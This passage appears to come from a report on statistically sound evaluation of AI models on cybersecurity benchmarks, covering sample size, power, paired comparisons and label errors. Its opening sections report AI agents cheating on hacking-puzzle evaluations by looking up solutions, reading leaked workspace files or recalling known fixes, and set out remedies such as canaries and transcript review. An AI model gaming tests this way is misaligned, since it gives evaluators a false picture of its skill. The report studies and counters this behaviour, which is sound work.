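However, cheating doesn't show that a model lacks the skill. When the instructions told Claude Opus 4.8 to solve the puzzles legitimately, it solved 20, all without cheating. Subtracting the cheated passes from an ordinary run would have badly underestimated the model's skill. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination only once and estimate that differences of up to four puzzles could be chance, but this difference is much larger.

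An earlier search of test records found far less cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench attempts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Dreadnode's comparable figure is 15% (78 of 506 attempts), since its 37.1% is a share of passes only. The more plausible reasons for the gap are Dreadnode's broader definition of cheating, newer models and built-in search tools. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may have suppressed cheating, but this is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI says its Cybench instructions did not ban looking up solutions.

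Milner and colleagues looked for evidence that the agent had done the work, and found it for 62% to 87% of correct answers, depending on the benchmark. Counting only those answers lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and considerably changed the models' ranking. Not all of the remaining answers came from cheating. Human reviewers examined 127 answers that had first appeared in an agent's reasoning and decided that the agent had worked out 115 of them.

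These studies used hacking puzzles, so their percentages don't apply to defensive benchmarks, but the same weakness appears there. Endor Labs, a software security company, found that coding agents sometimes reproduced known security fixes from memory or used information mistakenly left in their workspace. Models in the BOTS contest also earned points without seeing any logs.

### Remedies for cheating

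Telling agents not to cheat is easy, but eight of the 22 models still cheated to pass at least once under Dreadnode's strictest instructions, so evaluators also need to remove opportunities to cheat. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends limiting internet access, removing files that reveal solutions and adding tests that the agent can't see. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but agents in its security tests can install software and visit approved websites.

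Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that security benchmarks need stronger protection than other benchmarks, because an agent that is good at breaking into systems may also be good at breaking into the test. They recommend keeping the answers in a separate, isolated system. They suggest planting canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary turns up in an agent's output, the evaluator should discard the score. They also propose telling an agent to cheat and giving it a budget of, say, $10,000. If it can't cheat within that budget, and the real tasks cost less than that to solve, high scores are more likely to reflect skill.

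None of this prevents contamination from training data, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend regularly adding new tasks while keeping a fixed set for comparisons over time.

Limiting internet access has a drawback for defensive benchmarks, because looking things up is part of an analyst's job. A test that blocks every website also blocks the threat reports an analyst would read. CTI-REALM makes a sensible compromise by letting the agent search a fixed library of reports but not the open internet.

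Evaluators should also review the transcripts, the full records of what the agents did. CAISI uses several AI models to review them and has people check what the models flag. It found that the models were more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. It also recommends starting with models that flag too much, since people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cheating that the models missed.

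Simple shortcuts don't work well. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword search on the command that first produced the answer, but it flagged 28.2% of the answers backed by evidence and 29.0% of those that weren't, so it couldn't distinguish them. LLM judges do better, but Dreadnode's judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Kouremetis and colleagues added a program that searched for suspicious actions, had the judge recheck what it found, and sent the remaining disagreements to a person.

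### Where people still have to check

| Defensive task | Can a program grade it now? | What people should check |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and vulnerability labels | Yes | Questions on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer |
| Finding malicious events in logs | Yes, if the list of events is nearly complete | Events that agents report but the list omits |
| Writing detection rules | Yes, for recorded attacks | Rules that lose points for returning extra events |
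| Repairing flaws | It can reject most bad patches but can't confirm good ones | A sample of each model's accepted patches |
| Incident reports and cleanup plans | Only with an LLM judge | A sample of the judge's grades for each model |
| Putting alerts in order of urgency | Only in part | The correct order, which experts must agree on first |

If the list of correct answers for a log search is incomplete, grading against it penalizes the agents that find the most. dfbench's precision estimate has the same problem. When an agent ranks alerts by urgency, a program could check whether the real attacks were among its first ten, but not whether the other alerts were in the right order.

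Checking a sample costs much less than grading everything. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 300 of the 500 answers in the earlier example and rejects 200. Experts recheck 50 from each group and find that 5 of the accepted answers are wrong and 10 of the rejected ones are right. The estimated number of right answers is:

300 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.2 = 310

The recheck takes 25 hours and costs $1,500, a fifth of the cost of grading every answer by hand. The judge's total of 300 was close to the correct total only because its two kinds of error nearly canceled out. Those errors might not cancel out for another model's answers, especially if that model writes persuasively about things it never checked, so the sample should include answers from every model in the comparison.

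A sample of 50 accepted answers is large enough to reveal a badly biased judge but too small to decide a close comparison. If 5 of the 50 were accepted in error, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

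## How many questions it takes to tell two models apart

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, a model can score well partly because the questions happened to suit it. Suppose the freight company gives two models the same 100 questions, and one gets 54 right and the other 48. Another 100 questions on the same subjects could easily reverse the order. The third criterion is that a benchmark has enough questions that such luck can't explain a moderate gap.

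The calculations below treat questions as independent, meaning that luck on one is unrelated to luck on another. Many CyberSOCEval questions share a report, so they aren't quite independent, and the real margins of error are probably wider.

### The standard error of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical set of questions. A model's true accuracy is the share of that larger set it would answer correctly, and its benchmark score estimates that share.

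Let p be the true accuracy. Each question scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of that score, its average squared distance from p, is:

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent questions add up, so the total over n questions has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the score, is the square root:

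Standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For a model that scores 30% on CyberSOCEval's 609 malware questions, the standard error is √(0.21/609), or 1.86 percentage points. An estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval is 30% plus or minus 3.6 points. For a model that scores 48% on the 588 threat intelligence questions, the standard error is 2.06 points and the interval is 48% plus or minus 4.0 points.

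Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions. The malware exam would need 2,436.

The standard error measures only the variation due to chance in which questions were drawn. Deason and colleagues did not pick their questions at random from everything a SOC deals with, and a benchmark with a tiny standard error can still test the wrong things.

A comparison of two models involves two errors. If they are independent, their variances add:

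Standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In the freight company's test, each score has a standard error of about 5 points and the difference between two scores has a standard error of 7.1 points, so a 6-point lead is smaller than the typical error. The standard error of the difference is 2.63 points for two models near 30% on the malware exam and 2.91 points for two models near 48% on the threat intelligence exam.

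### Significance and power

If two models are equally good, the gap between their scores will exceed 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so a larger gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. The threshold is about 5.1 points on the malware exam and 5.7 on the threat intelligence exam.

Readers often check instead whether the two models' confidence intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. On the malware exam, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 7.3 points, so a 6-point gap is significant even though the intervals overlap. Deason and colleagues give an interval for each model's score but not for the gaps between scores, so this mistake is easy to make with their charts.

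The significance threshold limits false alarms. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a gap that really exists. If the true gap on the malware exam is exactly 5.1 points, luck will push the measured gap below the threshold half the time, and the power is only 50%. For a power of 80%, the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth only 20% of the time. The smallest gap d that a test detects with 80% power is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors of the difference. Writing out the standard error and solving for n gives the number of questions:

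n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / d²

Detecting a 5-point gap between two models that score near 50% takes about 1,570 questions (7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025). The other entries come from the same formula.

| True gap | Questions needed near 50% accuracy | Near 30% | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 330 | 140 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 1,320 | 560 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 3,660 | 1,570 |
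| 2 points | 9,800 | 8,230 | 3,530 |

The number of questions needed depends far more on the gap between two models' scores than on how high the scores are. Gaps shrink as models approach a perfect score, so easy exams are less promising than the last column suggests. Cutting a model's errors by a fifth raises its score by 10 points if it starts at 50%, but by only 2 points if it starts at 90%. Detecting that improvement takes about 390 questions in the first case and more than 3,000 in the second.

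### What CyberSOCEval can detect

By this formula, the minimum detectable effect is about 7.4 points for the malware exam and 8.2 for the threat intelligence exam. In 2025, the best and worst models were 13 points apart on malware before the bug fix (15% to 28%), 11 points apart after it (23% to 34%), and 10 points apart on threat intelligence. The exams could therefore separate the best model from the worst, but could not separate most of the models in between from each other. Six models took the threat intelligence exam, so adjacent models in the ranking were 2 points apart on average.

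| True gap | Chance that the malware exam detects it | Chance that the threat intelligence exam detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12% | 11% |
| 3 points | 21% | 18% |
| 5 points | 48% | 40% |
| 8 points | 86% | 78% |
| 10 points | 97% | 93% |

Low power also inflates the gaps that a test does detect. If one model is truly 2 points better, its lead on the malware exam will be significant only when chance raises the measured gap above 5.1 points. Anyone who published only the significant results would overstate the lead by a factor of at least two and a half.

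The exams roughly meet the third criterion if a "moderate" difference means 8 points, but a 5-point difference would be detected only about half the time, at least with this simple test.

The smallest gap worth detecting depends on how many alerts the buyer handles. By the earlier formula for time saved, a model that is 2 percentage points more accurate saves an extra 12 seconds per alert if each alert takes ten minutes. That adds up to 12 minutes a night for a team with 60 alerts, which the manager can safely ignore, but 15 hours a day for the organization with 4,500. Both figures assume that a one-point gain on the exam means a one-point gain on real alerts, which nobody has shown.

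Combining the two exams into one 1,197-question score would lower the minimum detectable effect somewhat, to about 5.5 points. But the combined score would hide the difference between a model that is good at malware and poor at threat intelligence and one that is mediocre at both.

Splitting the results makes small gaps between models harder to detect. According to Meta's *Malware Analysis*, the instructions for running that exam, the software reports scores by topic, difficulty and type of malware. If the 609 questions were spread evenly over the eight topics, each would have about 76, and the smallest detectable gap within a topic would be 21 points. Meta's *Threat Intelligence Reasoning* describes scores for each of the 45 reports, which have 13 questions on average, enough to detect a gap of about 55 points. Developers can use such breakdowns to look for weaknesses, but each category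 has too few questions to show reliably which of two models is better at, for example, analyzing ransomware.

Statistical power also matters when a study finds no difference. Deason and colleagues found no significant drop in scores from shortening the sandbox reports and concluded that the effect was negligible. But a simple comparison of two scores on this exam would miss a 2-point drop nearly nine times in ten, so the result can't rule out a small one. Most models did slightly worse with the shorter reports, which is some reason to think the drop was real. A SOC with a limited budget might still accept it, since shorter reports take less computing to process.

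A large exam is useful only if evaluators can ask all the questions. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4* documents a public version of the suite that includes CyberSOCEval. It reports an April 2026 run in which five models answered 14 malware questions and 13 threat intelligence questions. Four models got 3 of the malware questions right, and GPT-5 mini got 4. On threat intelligence, GPT-5 mini got 9 right, while GPT-5.4, a larger and newer model, got 7.

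Inspect Evals notes that the smaller OpenAI models matched or beat the larger ones on several tests. But with so few questions, the smallest detectable gap is around 50 points, and the formula is only approximate. The scores therefore give almost no evidence about which model is better, and Inspect Evals presents them as a check that its software works, not as a leaderboard. It used so few questions to save money, because a full run of the suite's eight tests would have cost an estimated $29 to $213 per model, or about $600 for all five.

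### The promised appendix

In the introduction to their revised paper from November 2025, Deason and colleagues promise an appendix that estimates the exam's power with a bootstrap, a method that reuses the existing results to simulate new exams. None of the paper's seven appendices contains this estimate. The team may have calculated it and left it out by mistake.

According to Meta, the official software reports the number and percentage of right answers, the number of answers it couldn't read, and the average Jaccard score. It doesn't report standard errors, so evaluators have to calculate those themselves.

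A bootstrap estimate of power for the malware exam would work like this:

1. Take two models' marks on all 609 questions.
2. Draw 609 questions at random from the exam, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will come up several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the gap between the two models on the drawn questions, and test whether it is significant.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of draws with a significant gap is the estimated power.

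Drawing 1,200 questions in the second step would estimate the power of an exam about twice as long.

A weakness of the method is that it estimates the power to detect a gap as large as the one in the data, which is partly due to chance. If that gap is at the significance threshold, the bootstrap will estimate the power at about 50% even if the models are equally good. To estimate the power to detect a 5-point gap, researchers would first have to change some of one model's marks at random until the gap was 5 points.

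Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for standard errors when the score is a simple average over many questions, because the ordinary formula is enough. The missing appendix therefore matters less, since readers can put the published scores into the power formula. But a bootstrap that draws the same questions for both models would also account for how often the models agree, which readers can't work out from the published scores.

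### Comparing models question by question

The power formula assumes that the two models' errors are independent. This is usually wrong when both models answer the same questions, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Much of that effect cancels out in the difference between the scores. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the two models on each question.

For example, two models might answer the same 600 questions with these results:

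| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 240 | 75 | 315 |
| Model A wrong | 45 | 240 | 285 |
| Total | 285 | 315 | 600 |

Model A scores 52.5% and Model B 47.5%. In an unpaired test, the standard error of the 5-point difference is 2.88 points, so the lead isn't significant (p = 0.08).

The 480 questions on which the models agree don't show which is better. On the other 120, Model A won 75 times and Model B 45 times. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and Model A would win about 60, with a standard deviation of 5.5. Its 75 wins are 2.7 standard deviations above 60, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Compared question by question, the same answers are clear evidence that Model A is better.

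To find the sample size, give each question +1 if only Model A is right, −1 if only Model B is right, and 0 if they agree. The average of these values is the gap, d. The average of their squares is the share of questions on which the models disagree, D. The variance is therefore D − d², and the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d²

| Share of questions on which the models disagree | Questions needed to detect a 5-point gap |
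|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 30% | 930 |
| 40% | 1,250 |
| 50% | 1,560 |

If two models each score near 50% and their answers are unrelated, they will disagree on about half the questions, which is why the last row nearly matches the unpaired result of 1,570 questions. If they disagree on only 20%, the test needs about 620 questions.

This could mean that CyberSOCEval meets the third criterion after all. If two models disagree on 20% of the questions, each of its exams can detect a gap of about 5 points between them. If they disagree on 30%, the smallest detectable gap is a little over 6 points. Deason and colleagues don't report how often their models disagreed, but they could calculate it from the marked answers without rerunning anything.

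Pairing is free for an evaluator who has run both models. It is impossible for a buyer who has only two percentages from two vendors' announcements. Miller recommends that anyone who tests several models publish the difference for each pair, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. From the correlation, a reader can calculate the paired standard error:

Paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

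In the 600-question example the correlation is 0.60, which reduces the standard error from 2.88 to 1.81 points.

Miller also gives an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point gap, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. CyberSOCEval has 1,197 in total, which is more than both figures, but in his example each question gets a score from 0 to 1, based on the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and he assumes that these scores are spread evenly over the range. All-or-nothing marks vary more, with a variance of 1/4 near 50% accuracy, compared with 1/12 in his example. With the same correlation of 0.5 between the models, an all-or-nothing exam would need about 2,180 questions to detect a 3-point gap.

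Partial credit can increase statistical power by reducing variance. At the same average, a score that allows fractions never has a larger variance than one that is only 0 or 1, and usually has a smaller one. But partial credit can also shrink the gap between models, because a weaker model earns something for its near misses. Comparing both scoring methods on the marked answers could settle whether CyberSOCEval's Jaccard score separates models better than exact match does.

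Some gaps are too small for pairing to help. In Mayoral-Vilches's test, his company's largest model answered only 10 more of the 478 malware questions correctly than its 30-billion-parameter model. That lead would be significant only if the two models had disagreed on fewer than about 25 questions, which is unlikely for models of such different sizes. A small model's 5-point gain when it could reason first narrowly misses significance in an unpaired test (p = 0.07), but it might well be significant in a paired test, since the same model answered the same questions both times.

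### Two gaps on CyberGym

CyberGym has 1,507 known vulnerabilities, enough to detect a gap of about 4 points between systems that score near 83%. Microsoft's MDASH scored 88.45% on it, and two other published scores are 83.1% and 81.8%.

| | 88.45% against 83.1% | 83.1% against 81.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 5.35 points | 1.3 points |
| Difference in vulnerabilities | About 81 | About 20 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.27 points | 1.39 points |
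| Difference divided by standard error | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.9 to 7.8 points | −1.4 to 4.0 points |

The first gap is very unlikely to be luck, since equally good systems would produce one that large only about once in 40,000 comparisons. The second could easily be luck (p = 0.35). The two lower-scoring systems may still differ, because the interval includes a lead of up to 4 points for one or 1.4 for the other. An unpaired test would need about 13,400 vulnerabilities to reliably detect a true gap of 1.3 points.

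The 20-item lead could be significant in a paired test, which requires results for each vulnerability, but only if the two systems' results differed on no more than about 100 of the 1,507 vulnerabilities. If their successes were unrelated, their results would differ on more than 430.

The significance test assumes that CyberGym's labels are correct, and it does not show what caused a gap. MDASH's lead is evidence for the whole system, not for any one model in it.

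### Ranking many models

A 5% risk of a false alarm is reasonable for one comparison, but a leaderboard involves many. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k models, so the six models that took the threat intelligence exam make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one pair would differ significantly would be about 37%. The top and bottom models are the pair most likely to differ significantly, and they are also the pair that would be compared in a headline.

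The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 15 pairs, a gap has to be significant at the 0.33% level, so it must be at least 2.94 standard errors instead of 1.96. The next table shows how this changes the sample size needed for an unpaired test.

| Models | Pairs | Significance level for each pair | Standard errors needed | Questions to detect a 5-point gap near 50% |
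|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% | 1.96 | 1,570 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.33% | 2.94 | 2,850 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.11% | 3.26 | 3,360 |
| 28 | 378 | 0.013% | 3.82 | 4,340 |

The number of questions needed grows more slowly than the number of pairs of models to compare. Going from 2 models to 28, the number Cisco tested in Sec-ACE, raises the number of pairs from 1 to 378 but less than triples the number of questions.

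On the threat intelligence exam, the correction raises the threshold for significance from 5.7 points to about 8.6. The 10-point gap between the best and worst models still exceeds it. Few other gaps can, because two models more than 8.6 points apart must be near opposite ends of the 10-point range.

The correction is stricter than necessary because the 15 comparisons overlap. A lucky score for one model affects all five of its comparisons. A SOC manager who chose which two models to compare before seeing any scores doesn't need the correction. A manager who only wants to know whether any of five other models differs from the one the SOC already uses makes five comparisons, so the threshold is about 7.5 points. In both cases, the manager has to choose the comparisons before seeing the results, because picking the two models that look furthest apart and testing only that pair is the same as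 testing all 15.

A leaderboard could avoid much of the problem by grouping models that the test can't separate instead of ranking them individually. Groups are less misleading than a rank based on four questions, although the boundaries between them are not always clear. The first and third models may differ significantly even when the test can't separate either from the second.

The winner's score also tends to be too high, because the top model is likely to have been lucky. If six models were equally accurate and each score had a standard error of 2.06 points, the highest score would average about 2.6 points above their true accuracy. With 28 models, it would average about 4 points above. The excess is smaller when models tend to get the same questions right, because chance then tends to move their scores up or down together. A manager can correct for this by retesting the top two or three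 models on fresh questions. The second test gives an unbiased score for each model and involves at most three comparisons.

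## What shared sources, repeated runs and few tasks do to the sample size

The sample sizes so far assume that every question is independent. But many questions share a document or a simulated attack, and a model that misunderstands the source may get several of them wrong. A benchmark with hundreds of such questions can therefore detect much less than it could if they were independent.

### Questions that share a report

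CyberSOCEval's 588 threat intelligence questions come from 45 reports, or about 13 per report. Suppose one report describes the group that attacked the freight company. A model that confuses the group's password stealer with its ransomware might miss questions about the software flaw, the victims and the right response because of that one mistake, so the three wrong answers would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

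The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar a model's results are within a report. At 0, its result on one question reveals nothing about the others. At 1, it gets all of a report's questions right or all of them wrong. If one question's score has variance v, the total over m questions has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv. Without the correlation it would be mv, so the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

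Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. Deason and colleagues don't report ρ for their exam, so the correlations in this table are assumptions.

| Assumed correlation within a report | Design effect | Effective sample size | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
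|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 588 | 8.2 points |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 367 | 10.3 points |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 266 | 12.1 points |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 127 | 17.5 points |

In 2025, the best and worst models were 10 points apart on this exam. If the correlation is 0.1, an unpaired test would detect a true gap of that size only about 64% of the time.

The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on two reading tests that, like the threat intelligence exam, have several questions per text. Clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on one test but only by 1.10 on the other, which implies design effects of 9.3 and 1.2. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.74 between math problems that differ only in details such as the numbers, and 0.037 between programming tasks from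 the same software project. The assumed correlation of 0.1 between questions about one report is plausible, but Deason and colleagues could measure it from the marked answers they already have.

Shared sources probably affect the malware exam less. The published drafting code writes at most one question per topic for each sandbox report, so a report should have no more than eight questions. With the same assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be at most 1.7, and the smallest detectable gap would rise from 7.4 points to at most 9.6.

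Adding reports increases the effective sample size much more than writing more questions about the same reports. As the number of questions per report grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of reports divided by ρ, so 45 reports with a correlation of 0.1 can never give an effective sample size above 450. Four questions on each of 147 reports would also make 588 questions, but with an effective sample size of 452 instead of 266. Qiu found the same pattern in real results. The score on 100 math problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10.

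### Questions that share an attack

ExCyTIn-Bench has 589 test questions but only eight simulated attacks, an average of 74 questions per attack. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 between results on questions about the same attack, the design effect is about 8.3 and the effective sample size is 71. Using all 7,542 questions the researchers generated would raise the effective sample size only to 79.

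Wu and colleagues argue that each attack is an independent episode, with its own attack events and randomly simulated harmless activity. This is a good reason to treat the attacks as independent of each other, but it doesn't make questions about the same attack independent.

They also publish the average reward for each attack, which is enough to calculate a clustered standard error. Let n be the total number of questions, n_c the number about attack c, s_c the model's average on that attack and s its overall average:

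Clustered standard error = √( Σ [n_c × (s_c − s)]² ) / n

Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606 overall, but its average for single attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. The formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points. Treating the questions as independent would give at most 2.0 points, so the 589 questions provide no more precision than about 145 independent ones. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.04, which is lower than the assumed 0.1 but still greatly reduces the effective sample size because there are so many questions per attack.

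Comparing two models on the same attacks recovers much of the lost precision. GPT-5.1 scored 0.582, 2.4 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and the two tended to do badly on the same attacks. Applying the formula to the difference between the models therefore gives a standard error of only 1.7 points. The lead still isn't significant. A standard error estimated from eight attacks is itself uncertain, so the lead would have to be about 2.4 standard errors, or 4 points, instead of the usual 1.96 standard errors. GPT-5.1 also did better on three of the eight attacks.

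Even this correction may be too small, because methods that estimate variation between sources need a reasonable number of sources. Qiu tested a bootstrap that redraws whole sources instead of single questions. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 math templates, but only 85% of the time with 10. The intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two software projects and never with one, because every redraw returned the same project. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from earlier models' results on the benchmark. For a typical submission to the programming benchmark, results from three earlier submissions were nearly as useful as results from ten.

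### Luck between runs

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts. For a given agent and settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. The agent then searched a single file in one run and ended with a broken repair, while in the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

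A benchmark score therefore contains two kinds of luck: which items the benchmark includes, and how each run happens to go. Let V_items be the variance in the model's chance of success from item to item, and V_runs the average variance between runs of one item. With n independent items and K runs of each:

Variance of the score = (V_items + V_runs / K) / n

Repeating runs reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding items also reduces the error from variation between items. For example, if a model succeeds half the time on 100 items, its variance of 0.25 might consist of 0.15 between items and 0.10 between runs.

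| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one run each | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 items, five runs each | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 500 items, one run each | 500 | 2.2 points |

Running each item five times cuts the standard error by about 18% and costs five times as much. Spending the same money on running new items would cut it by 55%.

It is realistic to assume that 40% of the variance comes from differences between runs. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for 500 tasks gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, so runs account for about half of the variance. For another agent, which averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, runs account for about a quarter.

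An evaluator who treats five runs of 100 items as 500 independent results will report a confidence interval that is too narrow. Measuring only the variation between runs is a similar mistake. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement at the median level of noise they observed. This is correct for the 500 tasks they used, but it doesn't show that the better agent would also win on a different 500.

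Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does not remove the need for repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature zero. Miller also warns that lowering the temperature can turn variation between runs into variation between items, which repeated runs cannot remove. For example, a model at temperature zero may always get an item right if it had a 60% chance at the normal setting, and always get an item wrong if it had a 40% chance.

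### Why repeats help more in paired comparisons

A paired comparison cancels much of the luck in which items the benchmark includes. It doesn't cancel luck between runs, because one model's lucky run is independent of the other's. Run-to-run variation therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining variance, which is the part that repeated runs reduce.

Suppose both models have the variances from the last example, and their chances of success on each item have a correlation of 0.8. The variance between items falls from 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 to 0.30 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. The variance between runs is still 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

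| 100 items | One run each | Five runs each | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference, unpaired | 7.1 points | 5.8 points | 18% |
| Standard error of the difference, paired | 5.1 points | 3.2 points | 38% |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that random variation between runs usually exceeds random variation between questions in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models run once each must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. Pairing results by question or averaging many runs alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

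The benefit is largest for similar models, such as two versions from the same training run, because the same items are hard for both. It is smaller when comparing a small specialized model with a large general one. Repeated runs have diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but by the same formula unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

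### Benchmarks with a few dozen tasks

depthfirst counts 40 tasks each in Cybench and CVE-Bench, two tests of hacking ability. With one yes-or-no result per task and scores near 50%, an unpaired comparison on 40 tasks has 80% power only for gaps of about 31 points. With 27 tasks, the number of examples that depthfirst uses to measure precision in dfbench, the figure is about 38 points. Results that aren't simply yes or no can do better. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on only ten CyberGym tasks, with three attempts each, because the runs were expensive. One attempt at ten tasks could detect a gap of about 63 points, and the extra attempts would improve on that only modestly.

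At these sizes, the usual confidence interval also fails, because its standard error is calculated from the measured score. A model that solves all 27 tasks has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval implies that the model would never miss a task. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

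For a single model on independent tasks, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy that would put the measured score within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at that true accuracy. With a measured score p, n tasks and z = 1.96:

Wilson interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Tasks solved out of 27 | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
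|---|---|---|
| 14 | 33% to 71% | 34% to 69% |
| 26 | 89% to 103% | 82% to 99% |
| 27 | 100% to 100% | 88% to 100% |

The two intervals are similar for mid-range scores, but near the maximum only the Wilson interval makes sense. For a perfect score, a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely runs from 87.7% to 99.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

Bayesian methods are more useful when the data are more complex. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that accounted for shared sources gave reliable intervals for small clustered benchmarks. The same approach works for F1 scores, which aren't simple averages.

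When two models are compared on the same yes-or-no tasks, an evaluator can calculate the exact probability of a result arising by chance by treating each task on which the models differ as a coin toss. If they differ on five tasks, one model or the other would win all five by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, of the time. With six tasks, the figure is 3%. A model therefore needs at least six more wins than losses for significance at the 5% level, which is a lead of 22 percentage points on 27 tasks or 15 on 40.

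A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a SOC manager also needs to know how often it will succeed. People often defend small benchmarks by saying that the tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Wang accepts this in extreme cases, since one solution to an important open problem would be impressive by itself.

### Wrong labels and saturation on CyberGym

More items reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they don't correct a benchmark's consistent errors. In Level 1 of CyberGym, an agent receives a description of a known vulnerability and the vulnerable code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The best single model scored 17.9% when the benchmark launched in June 2025. By the time depthfirst called on the industry to move on from Level 1, several companies were claiming more than 90%.

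With 1,507 tasks, the gap between scores of 90% and 95% is more than five standard errors, so luck in the choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain it. But depthfirst argues that such a gap may reflect optimization for the benchmark more than a real difference in ability. It found that some failures came from limits in the testing software, or from descriptions, patches and answer keys that didn't match. depthfirst has its own benchmark to promote, but an independent audit supports its concern about the labels.

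Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined the materials for all 1,507 tasks and judged 338 of them (22.4%) inconsistent. In 110 tasks, the description and the patch both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash report. CyberGym accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one, and this rule can go wrong in both directions:

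- An input can pass by triggering the wrong flaw, if the repaired version happens to fix that flaw too. In one task about a font-processing library, the agent's input triggered a flaw in a different part of the code and still passed.
- An input that triggers the right flaw can fail if the repair was incomplete, because it then crashes both versions. Ding and Wu judged that 217 of the repaired versions still contained some or all of the original flaw.

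Ding and Wu then checked one complete run by the model GLM-5.3, which had passed 1,286 tasks. In 89 of them the input triggered the wrong flaw, and in another 10 there wasn't enough evidence to tell. No longer counting these 99 as passes lowered the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. The usual 95% interval around 85.3% extends 1.8 points either way, so the drop is more than three times the margin of error. A language model made many of the judgments, and Ding and Wu say these judgments need independent validation.

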